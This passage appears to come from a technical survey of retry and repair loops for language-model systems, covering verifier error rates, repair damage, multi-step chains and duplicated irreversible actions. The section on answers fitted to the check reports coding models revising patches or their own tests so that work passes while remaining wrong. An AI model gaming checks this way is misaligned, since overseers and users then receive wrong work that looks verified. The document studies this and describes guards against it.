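In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If the program must assign the attempts in advance, the chance that attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed is p(1 − p)^k, which is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). A fifth attempt is therefore most valuable on a task with p = 20%, where this chance is 8.2%. The chance is 4.1% at p = 5% and almost zero at p = 95%, where one of the first four attempts will nearly always have succeeded.

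Bae nevertheless found that at least 13 of 221 papers on dividing computation among tasks use methods that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. On benchmarks that the model mostly solves, the best such method achieved at least half of the possible gain over giving every task the same number of attempts. On hard benchmarks, it achieved at most 13% of the possible gain, even when it used the true success rates.

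When a verifier checks each attempt and the program can choose what to try next as it goes, Bae finds that the gain comes from information about the tasks and depends little on which standard policy is used. Using success rates from a related model's earlier runs on the same tasks raised the share of tasks solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no policy he tested did better than giving every unsolved task one attempt in turn. His evidence comes mainly from stored answers to maths, code and proof problems, so it applies better to recurring tasks, such as a regression test suite, than to new questions from users.

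The gain also almost disappeared when f reached 5%. On a task that the model solves 5% of the time, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, so extra attempts mostly add errors. Earlier runs help only if false acceptances are much rarer than right answers.

When tasks share a budget, a false acceptance also frees attempts for other tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a policy that keeps working on a task until the verifier accepts an answer. At intermediate budgets, false acceptances raised the number of tasks the policy solved correctly, because it stopped working on hard problems sooner. That count ignores the harm from the wrong answers it released. If each wrong answer counted against the policy, it would be better to abandon the hard problem and report it as unresolved.

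### Retries by a weak model against one attempt by a strong one

Stroebl and colleagues gave a short proof that a cheap, weak model with retries cannot always match an expensive, strong one, however many attempts it makes. On any one task, the loop releases a right answer with probability at most tp/s. Averaging this limit over all tasks gives a ceiling on the weak model's success rate, whatever the cap on attempts. If the strong model's unchecked success rate is above that ceiling, the weak model can never match it.

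The accuracy limit for a mixture of tasks is the average of the limits for each task. In the 80/20 mixture that limit is 86.2%, so retries cannot match a model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt. Pooling all the first attempts would give a limit of 97%, which is too high because most of the answers accepted on the first attempt are for easy tasks.

Whether the proof applies to a given pair of models has to be measured. Stroebl and colleagues estimated the ceilings of a range of models on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests as the verifier. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and some fell below the rate at which GPT-4o solved the tasks in one attempt. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong. Some estimates were also uncertain, because Command Light,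 a weak model, produced no accepted program for many HumanEval tasks even in 1,000 attempts at each.

Weaker models have lower ceilings, although Iyengar measured a higher f for stronger models. These findings are compatible because a ceiling depends on p as well as f.

The proof concerns right answers per request, so it doesn't show that the weak model must release more errors. With one checked attempt, the model in the mixture releases a wrong answer on 2.3% of requests, while an unchecked model with a 90% success rate does so on 10%. But the weaker model also gives fewer right answers, 73 per 100 requests instead of 90.

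More recent work found many cases where retries do close the gap. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared small Qwen coding models given eight attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family given one. The program generated all eight attempts at once and, among those that passed the visible tests, released the one the model gave the highest probability. If none passed, it released the most probable of all eight, so every task got an answer. An answer counted as right if it passed the hidden tests.

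| Benchmark | 3B model, eight attempts | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The 7B model matched or beat the 32B model on all four sets. On an Nvidia B200, it was 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the memory. Because every task got an answer, its errors per request on HumanEval+ fell to 10.6%, compared with 14.9% for the larger model.

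These results are consistent with the proof. The 32B model's success rate was low enough for the smaller model to reach, whereas the 3B model's was not on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench with eight attempts. The comparison also favours the small model because only it used the tests. The 14B model with eight attempts did better than the 7B model on every set.

Galanti and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing how often a model solves a task from whether it can solve it at all. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model's success rate per attempt was 8.7 points below the 32B model's, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 50 attempts was only 1.4 points lower. Most of the larger model's advantage there was that it succeeded more often per attempt, which retries can make up for. On LiveCodeBench, the difference after 50 attempts was still 5.7 points.

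Their tests came with the benchmarks, and results were weaker when the model had to write its own. With a compressed 7B model and 50 attempts on BigCodeBench, using the benchmark's visible tests led to a right answer on 67.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% using the model's own tests. Many right and wrong programs gave identical results on the model's tests, so no method could have reliably chosen between them from those results.

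Small models also have trouble picking out right answers directly. For each of a set of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) gave several models the same 32 candidate solutions and asked them to choose one. GLM-5.2, a frontier model, closed 53% of the gap between choosing at random and always finding a right solution when one existed. The small models closed 28% to 31%. A weak model that verifies its own answers may therefore miss much of the possible gain from retries.

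One response is to combine several weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced *Weaver*, the score-combining system that Iyengar tested, and reports that it reduced the gap between producing and selecting a right answer by 14.5% on average. Combining verifiers can raise a weak model's maximum accuracy, but only on tasks where the model sometimes produces a right answer. On LiveCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues found no right program for 57% of tasks even after 500 attempts.

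## Retries that use the rejected answer

The formulas so far assume that every retry is a redraw, a new answer to the original prompt. The Chicago assistant uses repairs, in which the program shows the model its rejected answer, the verifier's message or both, and asks for a correction. A redraw doesn't change the model's chance of success on a task, but a repair can change both that chance and the false-accept rate.

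If p′ and f′ are the rates on the second attempt, a loop capped at two attempts releases a wrong answer on this share of requests:

f(1 − p) + (1 − s) × f′(1 − p′).

With the strong model from earlier (p = 80%, t = 95%, f = 10%), 22 of every 100 requests need a retry after the first attempt. The table compares a redraw with three hypothetical kinds of repair.

| Second attempt, per 100 requests | Right answers added | Wrong answers added | Still unresolved |
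|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw | 16.7 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Repair that raises p to 90% | 18.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Repair that copies the rejected answer half the time | 8.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 |
| Repair that raises f to 50% | 16.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

A retry that copies the rejected answer wastes an attempt but adds no errors if the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict. If the verifier is a model that samples its verdicts, each copy of a wrong answer has another chance to pass. The last kind of repair is the hardest to detect. Compared with a redraw, it returns as many right answers and leaves fewer requests unresolved, but it adds five times as many wrong answers.

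### What the verifier's message adds

Error messages help most when they identify the fault. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at 164 HumanEval and 257 MBPP problems, showing them the failed program and the error each time. Every model improved by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong output.

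Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. For four of the models, Arimbur also sampled five independent programs per HumanEval problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Repair solved more problems with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), the same number with Qwen3 32B, and fewer with Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). The largest gap is about six problems. The repairs ran at temperature zero and the independent samples at 0.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message. Because the same tests guided the repairs and decided the score, the study can't show whether repair led to more wrong programs that pass.

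Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested the content of the message more directly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. Aphale and Singh allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs and reset the scene before each retry.

| What the retry prompt contained | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Original task only | 68.3% |
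| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure, where available | 86.1% |
| The same advice on every retry | 86.1% |
| Matched advice and the failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The advice consisted of short rules, such as grasping the object before lifting it. It raised recovery by 17 points, but matching it to the failure showed no benefit. If the gain comes from general guidance about the task, that guidance can go into the first prompt. On 700 new scenes, a guided prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although its general instructions also differed from those in the standard prompt. A better first prompt also lowers the error rate of unchecked attempts.

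Retrying with unsuitable advice can work less well than redrawing. On a task where the robot arm had to grip a nut by its rim, the template's instruction was to grasp the centre, and the recovery rate was 82.5%, compared with 97.5% for redraws.

### Copying the rejected answer

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, studied whether seeing the failed program is itself harmful. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 MBPP+ tasks with up to eight retries, all sampled at the same temperature. One retry prompt was a placebo that included the failed program, with no feedback except that it was wrong.

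| What the retry prompt added | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (redraw) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test output had a solve rate 12 points higher than a single attempt but 6 points lower than redraws. The test output had no measurable benefit over the placebo at any model size. The differences between methods for the 7B model could be due to chance.

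Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which the model edits its failed program instead of trying a different approach. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of redraws. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the first prompt had no measurable effect, so a longer prompt alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

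Anchoring does more harm when the first attempt is poor. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt, and with the placebo it ended 13.8 points behind redraws. Qwen 7B solved 71% and ended 1.9 points behind. Arimbur's results fit this pattern, since repair did worse than independent samples only with the weakest of the four models. *Dr. Boot* (2025) also found that on MBPP repair rarely beat sampling twice as many programs, even with models trained to repair. On APPS, another set of programming problems, repair came close to matching the doubled sampling and sometimes beat it.

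### Redraw and repair on the same 72 tasks

These experiments count solved tasks, so they don't show how many wrong answers a loop would release. That number can be calculated from *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, in which Fedir Rykhtik used one set of checks to control the loop and a stricter set to grade the results. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, ran on a local computer and attempted 72 tasks: 40 HumanEval+ problems, 16 database queries and 16 shell commands.

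Each model answered every task once. If the check rejected the answer, Rykhtik tried both a redraw and a repair from that same first answer. For the repair, the model was given the rejected answer and the check's message. Each policy allowed one retry and released the second answer even if the check rejected that too.

Ornith's right answers rose from 37 to 43 with redraw and to 38 with repair. Gemma's rose from 40 to 45 with redraw and to 46 with repair. None of the four planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Repair did worse than redraw on five of Ornith's tasks and better on none, while for Gemma it did better on three and worse on two. Each step used only one sampled answer, so another run could easily change the order.

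We can use the study's counts to work out what would have happened if the program had withheld rejected answers.

| Policy, 72 tasks per model | Ornith: right / wrong / no answer | Ornith: errors per request | Gemma: right / wrong / no answer | Gemma: errors per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked attempt | 37 / 35 / 0 | 48.6% | 40 / 32 / 0 | 44.4% |
| One attempt, withhold if rejected | 37 / 17 / 18 | 23.6% | 40 / 9 / 23 | 12.5% |
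| Redraw, release the last answer | 43 / 29 / 0 | 40.3% | 45 / 27 / 0 | 37.5% |
| Redraw, then withhold | 43 / 20 / 9 | 27.8% | 45 / 10 / 17 | 13.9% |
| Repair, release the last answer | 38 / 34 / 0 | 47.2% | 46 / 26 / 0 | 36.1% |
| Repair, then withhold | 38 / 22 / 12 | 30.6% | 46 / 10 / 16 | 13.9% |

Withholding rejected answers would have cut errors far more than either kind of retry did. It would have lost no right answers, because the check never rejected one. Withholding Ornith's rejected first answers without retrying would have halved its errors per request. If rejected answers are withheld, a redraw for Ornith adds six right answers and three wrong ones, while a repair adds one right answer and five wrong ones. Redraws and repairs are nearly equal for Gemma.

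Ornith's repairs did badly mainly because only 1 of the 18 was right, compared with 6 of its 18 redraws. The check accepted 5 of the 17 wrong repairs (f = 29%) and 3 of the 12 wrong redraws (f = 25%), a difference that means little with so few answers.

Neither method could correct the wrong first answers that the check had accepted, 17 from Ornith and 9 from Gemma. Even if every retry had succeeded, Ornith would have reached only 55 right answers out of 72, and Gemma 63.

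### Damage to answers that were already right

The repairs in Rykhtik's study had no right answers to damage, but they would have with a verifier that makes false rejections. If q is the share of rejected answers that are right, the success rate of a repair is

p′ = (1 − q)α + q(1 − β),

where α is the probability that a repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and β is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. For the strong model, 4 of the 22 rejected answers are right, so q is 18%. For the weak model (p = 20%), q is only 1.4%. Damage therefore matters more when the model is good. Leaving a right answer unchanged doesn't help much either, because a verifier that always gives the same verdict will reject it again.

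Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, combine α and β with the verifier's two error rates, f and 1 − t, in a four-parameter model of repair. If every answer goes through repair whatever the verifier decides, and a share Q of the answers are right, the share after one round is

Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Repair raises this share only if Q is below the break-even point, α/(α + β). The researchers measured both rates in eight settings, covering GSM8K and MATH-500 problems and the use of software tools. In seven of these settings, they also compared the original answers with the results of five rounds of unconditional repair.

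| Setting | Wrong answers fixed (α) | Right answers damaged (β) | Right before repair | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B, normal repair | 42.3% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B, altered problem | 32.0% | 78.6% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B, altered problem | 0% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 7.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B, altered problem | 1.4% | 86.2% | 50.7% | 4.7% |
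| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B, altered problem | 5.1% | 93.8% | 80.3% | 5.7% |
| MATH-500, Qwen Math 7B | 2.0% | 61.7% | 79.8% | 15.0% |
| Tool use, single call | 14.7% | 61.5% | 81.2% | 37.2% |
| Tool use, several turns | 4.8% | 3.7% | Not compared | About the same as before |

Six of the eight settings got steadily worse. In at least four of the six, the researchers had deliberately changed a number or condition in the copy of the problem that the repairing model saw, so these figures don't describe ordinary repair. In one GSM8K problem with a charge every 10 minutes, the model correctly answered 75 dollars, but only four of the verifier's eight votes were in favor of the answer. The repair prompt gave the interval as 17 minutes, and the model changed its answer to 40 dollars. The wrong answer got six votes, and the loop released it.

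Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, measured how often a retry makes a right answer wrong, without altering the problems. Qwen3-4B answered each question, then checked its work and changed the answer if the checks failed. This second pass turned right answers into wrong ones on 2.2% of MATH500 questions, 1.3% of GSM8K questions and 5.9% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Dividing these rates by the share of first answers that were right gives a β of 4%, 1% and 8%, respectively. These values are far below the 62% that Wu, Shen and colleagues measured on MATH-500, perhaps partly because Dip and colleagues told the model to keep any answer that passed its checks.

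Even with a low β, a second pass can lower accuracy if it rarely repairs wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, the second pass corrected about 1.8% of all answers and turned 5.9% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. Those figures give an α of about 7.5% and a break-even point of about 49%, well below the first-pass accuracy of 76.5%. On MATH500, the break-even point is about 92%, and the second pass raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%. Many of the first attempts on MATH500 had hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and doubling that limit gave 76.0% accuracy without a second pass.

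### Deciding when to stop

A loop that stops as soon as the verifier accepts an answer avoids much of this damage, because right answers usually pass. In the altered GSM8K setting with Qwen 3B, stopping when a majority of eight votes accepted the answer left 69.0% of answers right, compared with 11.6% after five unconditional repairs and 70.0% with no repair.

Wu, Shen and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on the break-even point. The program uses Bayes' rule to turn the verifier's votes into a probability b that the current answer is right. It repairs the answer if

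(1 − b)α > bβ,

which is the same as b < α/(α + β), and otherwise releases it. In that setting, the verifier accepts 82.3% of right answers and 36.4% of wrong ones on each vote, and the break-even point is 29%. If four of the eight votes accept a first answer, b is 27% and the program tries a repair. With five, b is 75% and it stops. On the first answer, then, the rule with these rates makes the same decisions as a majority vote.

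In practice the program has to estimate the rates from repeated unlabelled votes and up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after a repair. With estimated rates, the rule produced right answers on 72.2% of 500 GSM8K problems and averaged 0.72 repairs per problem. That is 60.6 percentage points better than five unconditional repairs, the comparison emphasised in the paper, but only 2.2 points better than no repair (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8). Because the program always releases an answer, its error rate is 27.8%, against 30.0% for unchecked attempts.

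The same rule got 69.4% right with the true rates, less than with the estimates. The estimates of f were too low, which probably made the program give acceptances more weight and stop sooner, and this happened to help because repairs were so harmful. With the normal repair prompt, the rule got 84.5% right, up from the original 74.0% but below the 87.5% from five unconditional repairs.

The model also assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds. In the altered Qwen 3B setting, it predicts that repeated repair will level off at about 29% correct answers, but the measured share fell to 12%. With the normal prompt, the share of wrong answers fixed dropped from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first.

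The rule fails when the verifier can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3 8B accepted right answers only 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so its votes gave little basis for estimating its error rates. The rule then got 22.3% right, compared with 80.3% for no repair. A simpler fallback, which kept the current answer unless a new one received at least five more of the eight votes, got 79.3% right, still slightly below no repair.

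### Answers fitted to the check

A repair can also change a wrong answer just enough to pass the check. The risk is greatest when the message shows exactly what the check requires, because the model can satisfy that one case without solving the task.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) studied this with the 449 coding tasks mentioned earlier, for which the same model wrote both the patches and the tests. When a patch failed its test, the model could revise the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on every patch that passed.

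One task was to make Django's administration pages display stored data as JSON. The revised patch converted values to JSON and passed the model's own test, which used one simple value. However, it showed a blank placeholder for any value that couldn't be converted. The hidden tests required the page to show such values in their original form, so the patch failed.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a fifth of the patches that passed without revision were wrong, compared with nearly two-thirds of the 22 that passed only after revision. With GPT-4o, the share of wrong patches rose from a third to about three-fifths. If the program had withheld patches that never passed, Claude's revisions would have raised errors per request from about 11% to 14%.

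Task difficulty, as well as fitting, could have raised the share of passing patches that were wrong. The patches that needed revision were probably for harder tasks, and that share can rise on harder tasks even with independent redraws. Ahmed and colleagues didn't run redraws for comparison, but they did try hiding the test from the model and telling it only whether the patch had passed. Fewer revised patches passed, but more than half of those were still wrong. A model can't copy details from a test it hasn't seen, so task difficulty and weak tests may explain much of the increase. Each group contained only 14 to 22 patches, too few to separate the causes.

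Better tests reduced the problem, but when the loop used the benchmark's own tests for the issue, 6% of Claude's passing patches and 11% of GPT-4o's still broke something else in the project.

A program can guard against fitting by keeping some tests out of the repair messages and requiring the final answer to pass those too. In the invented example at the start of this section, the repair that raises f to 50% adds 2.2 wrong answers per 100 requests. If the held-back tests caught 80% of these and passed every right answer, about 0.4 would remain, the same as with a redraw. If an answer fails the held-back tests, the program should withhold it and not ask for another repair, because even from a bare rejection the model learns that it needs to change something.

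## Tasks with many steps and actions that take effect at once

In many tasks, each step uses the result of the one before. An assistant preparing a sales report might find the files, extract the figures, convert the currencies and add up the totals. If it gets one exchange rate wrong and nothing catches the mistake, the total will be wrong even if every later step is right.

We can treat each step as a separate request, so p, t, f and K describe a single step. Without checks, a chain of n steps gives a wrong result with probability 1 − p^n. If a verifier checks every step, an accepted step is wrong with probability q = f(1 − p)/s, and the error rate among finished chains is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

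Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets 95% of them right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. Checking lowers the error rate per step from 5% to 0.55%.

| Policy, per 100 chains of 20 steps | Right | Wrong | Unresolved | Errors per finished chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 35.8 | 64.2 | 0 | 64.2% |
| One attempt per step | 12.9 | 1.5 | 85.6 | 10.5% |
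| Up to two attempts per step | 75.4 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 10.5% |
| Up to three attempts per step | 88.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 10.5% |

Retries matter more here than for a single answer. Without them, a verifier that rejects only 9% of steps stops 86% of the chains. With up to three attempts per step, nearly every chain finishes, and the average chain takes about 22 attempts instead of 20.

A long chain also needs a much better verifier. To keep errors among finished chains below a target d, it is enough that f is no higher than

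tp/(1 − p) × d/(n − d).

For a target error rate of 1%, the verifier in the example could accept at most 18% of wrong answers on a one-step task, but only 0.9% on a 20-step task.

### What the chain formula assumes

Liu and colleagues assume in the unchecked formula that errors at different steps are independent and that the result is right only if every step is right. The formula with checks also requires p, t and f to be the same at every step. Zhao and colleagues show that the error rate is still at most nq, or 11% in the example, if these rates change after a wrong step has passed the check.

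If some chains are harder than others, the unchecked formula overstates the number of failures. Suppose the model gets every step right on half the chains and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but only 44% of 20-step chains fail, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the formula for unchecked answers by having GPT-6 Astra work through their 16-step arithmetic chains without checks. They predicted that 44.8% of chains would be right, and 51 of 100 were, a difference that chance could explain.

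The success rate per step could also fall as a task gets longer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measured this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each model's error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The puzzle suits this test because every step is a similar small move, unlike the steps in most office work. Even if the error rate stays constant, a million-step task has at least a 50% chance of success only if fewer than about 7 steps in 10 million are wrong.

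### Checking each step or a whole segment

A program can also let the model complete a segment of several steps before checking them. If the check fails, the program rolls back to the last accepted state, called a checkpoint, and repeats the segment. This needs fewer checks, but one wrong step means repeating the whole segment.

The next table uses the same 20-step task with no cap on attempts. It assumes that the verifier judges a segment as accurately as a single step, which is optimistic for long segments.

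| Steps between checks | Errors per finished chain | Steps generated | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 11.2% | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 32.8 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.9% | 49.4 | 2.5 |

Checking every four steps instead of every step adds less than one percentage point to the error rate and removes over 70% of the checks. Checking only at the end more than doubles the number of steps generated, because 64% of complete chains contain an error and the program has to restart most of them.

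Zhao and colleagues derive the cheapest interval for a perfect verifier. Let c be the cost of a check, measured in steps. A segment of k steps costs k + c to generate and check, and it passes with probability p^k, so it takes 1/p^k tries on average. With n/k segments, the expected cost of the chain is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c)/p^k.

The cost is lowest at

k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln p.

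When errors are rare and checks take little work, k* is close to √(c/(1 − p)). In the 20-step example, if a check takes as much work as a step, k* is 3.9. Checking every four steps then takes as much work as 30.7 steps, compared with 42.1 for checking each step and 58.6 for checking only at the end.

J. W. Young's rule for how often a long-running program should save its work also includes the square root. His interval is √2 times as long because he assumes that a crash loses half a segment on average, whereas this policy always finishes the segment before checking it.

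The law applies when a check takes the same amount of work however long the segment is. If the work grows in proportion to the number of steps the check must read, checking after each step takes the least work. The law minimises total work rather than errors, because a perfect verifier never accepts a wrong segment, whatever its length.

Combining imperfect step checks with perfect segment checks can take less work than using either kind alone. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps, p = 95%, t = 95% and f = 1%, in which checking one step takes 0.2 times as much work as generating it, and a perfect segment check takes as much work as generating two steps. Using only perfect checks takes at least 1.81 times as much work as generating all the steps once. Using only step checks, with two per step to keep chain errors below 5%, takes 1.63 times as much. Using one check per step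 plus a perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 times as much and leaves no errors.

An algorithm can also step back at random instead of rolling back to a fixed checkpoint. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* presents one such algorithm, VGB, for use with verifiers that score unfinished answers. Small errors in these scores can build up during generation until standard methods fail badly. VGB's probability of stepping back depends on the verifier's scores and the model, and the paper proves that this makes generation more robust to the verifier's errors.

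### Chains of problems with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues built chains of 16 problems from MATH-500 in which each problem needed the answer to an earlier one. They used 30 chains to set up the methods and 70 others to compare them.

| Method | Every link right | Final answer right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 64 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One step at a time, with the full history | 65 of 70 | 67 of 70 | Not checked by a verifier; 35,124 |
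| One step at a time, with only the needed results and a verifier | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The difference between 64 and 70 correct chains can't be attributed entirely to the verifier, because the checked method also split the task into steps and gave the model only the results it needed. Splitting the task made little difference on its own, since the full-history method got 65 chains right without a verifier. But the checked method's prompts were much shorter than the full-history method's, which may also have helped. A fair test of the verifier would use the same short prompts with and without it.

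The samples are also small. If the single call and the checked method were equally reliable, there would be about a 3% chance that the same method did better on all six chains where their results differed. For the checked method and the full-history method, whose results differed on five chains, the chance is about 6%.

Three chains reached the right final answer despite a wrong link, one with the single call and two with the full history. An error in one step therefore doesn't always make the final answer wrong, but the chain formula counts these cases as failures.

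In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues returned to the arithmetic chains to test whether they could use the theory to choose in advance the policy that would keep failures below 10% at the lowest cost. Using separate calibration data, they fixed a rule for choosing among unchecked runs, repeated sampling, step checks, rollback, and step checks combined with rollback. Under this rule, they chose rollback every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and had the lowest cost of those that met the target, at 25.2, as predicted.

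In a related test, each check counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and the best intervals between checks among those tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, again as predicted. These results support the formula used for the predictions, but they depend on an unusually good verifier of a kind that few real tasks have. An ordinary program checked each segment by combining the known constants of the arithmetic, so it could have solved the task without the model.

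### When a rejected attempt has already acted

The error rates so far apply when a rejected attempt has no lasting effect. That is true of a draft answer, but not of an email the model has sent or a payment it has made. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for systems that run long tasks, keeps rejected results out of the system's saved state. This guarantee doesn't cover outside tools, which may have acted before the check.

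Suppose the strong model from earlier (p = 80%, t = 95%, f = 10%) sends a customer an email on every attempt, and the verifier checks each email after it is sent. With up to three attempts per request, the model sends about 127 emails per 100 requests, of which about 25 are wrong. With one unchecked attempt per request, it would send 100 emails, of which 20 would be wrong. Customers therefore receive more wrong emails with the loop, even though only 2.6% of the emails that the verifier accepts are wrong.

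The remedy is to check the action before carrying it out. The model drafts the email, the verifier checks the draft, and the program sends it only if the verifier accepts it. The ordinary retry formula then applies, provided the program sends the email exactly once.

That last condition can fail because of the network. If a program sends a request and gets no reply, the request may have been lost, or the service may have carried it out and the reply was lost. In the second case, retrying creates a duplicate. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a case from 1 May 2026. An outside service sent a request that started an agent run, but a proxy server in between returned an error. Eight seconds later the outside service sent the identical request again, which could have started a second run. The developers fixed the problem that day by storing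 each reply for 30 seconds and returning it if the same request arrived again.

### Checking the state before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a simple precaution. After an unclear reply, the program looks up whether the action has already happened:

1. If it has, the program reports success and doesn't retry.
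2. If the evidence is inconclusive, the program waits and looks again.
3. If it hasn't, the program sends the request once more.

The check has to cover everything the action was meant to do. An invoice record may exist but lack its amount, so finding the record isn't enough.

An agent using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite activated customer accounts and recorded invoices in a simulator. Activating an account included sending one welcome message. The simulator added timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent duplicated an action.

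| Fault level | Customer, retry at once | Customer, check first | Invoice, retry at once | Invoice, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 25 runs, and four of the six reductions were statistically significant. The comparison favours the agent that checks, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking. At the high fault level, a quarter of updates were slow to appear. This probably explains many of the remaining duplicates, because the program checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

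The agent that retried immediately still completed the invoice task in 96% to 100% of runs. A verifier that checked only whether the invoice was recorded correctly would have accepted nearly all of those runs, including most of the ones with duplicate writes.

In a separate run of the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested an agent that checked but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated actions in 20%. When the agent could retry after checking, it succeeded in 72% and duplicated actions in 28%. The difference is small, but it shows that retries can cause more failures than they fix.

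### Requests that are still in progress

Looking up the state doesn't help if the first request is merely slow. *RetryBench* (2026) bases its tests on this ambiguity, in which the same empty result can mean that the action failed, is still running, or has finished without becoming visible. A retry that happens to work may therefore have been an unjustified risk.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often AI agents duplicate actions. Nine recent models carried out tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases on simulated services, while a hidden record counted every action. Most tests included an instruction to do everything exactly once. When a reply was lost after the action had finished, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they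 duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, and the models received no error message.

Li proves that better reasoning can't solve the second problem. A lost request and a slow one look identical until the slow one takes effect. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must therefore resend it at some point, and if the original was only slow, both requests can take effect. Waiting works only if there is a known limit on the delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84%.

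A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out requests with the same label at most once, so a retry is safe whether the first request was lost, slow or finished. When Li let every action accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry, which is a reason to have the program assign keys instead of the model.

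Keys work only if the service supports them and the program sends them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one payment protocol requires a key for checkout requests through its web interface but makes it optional in the version for AI agents. Keys can also expire, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns against treating an expired key as permission to retry.

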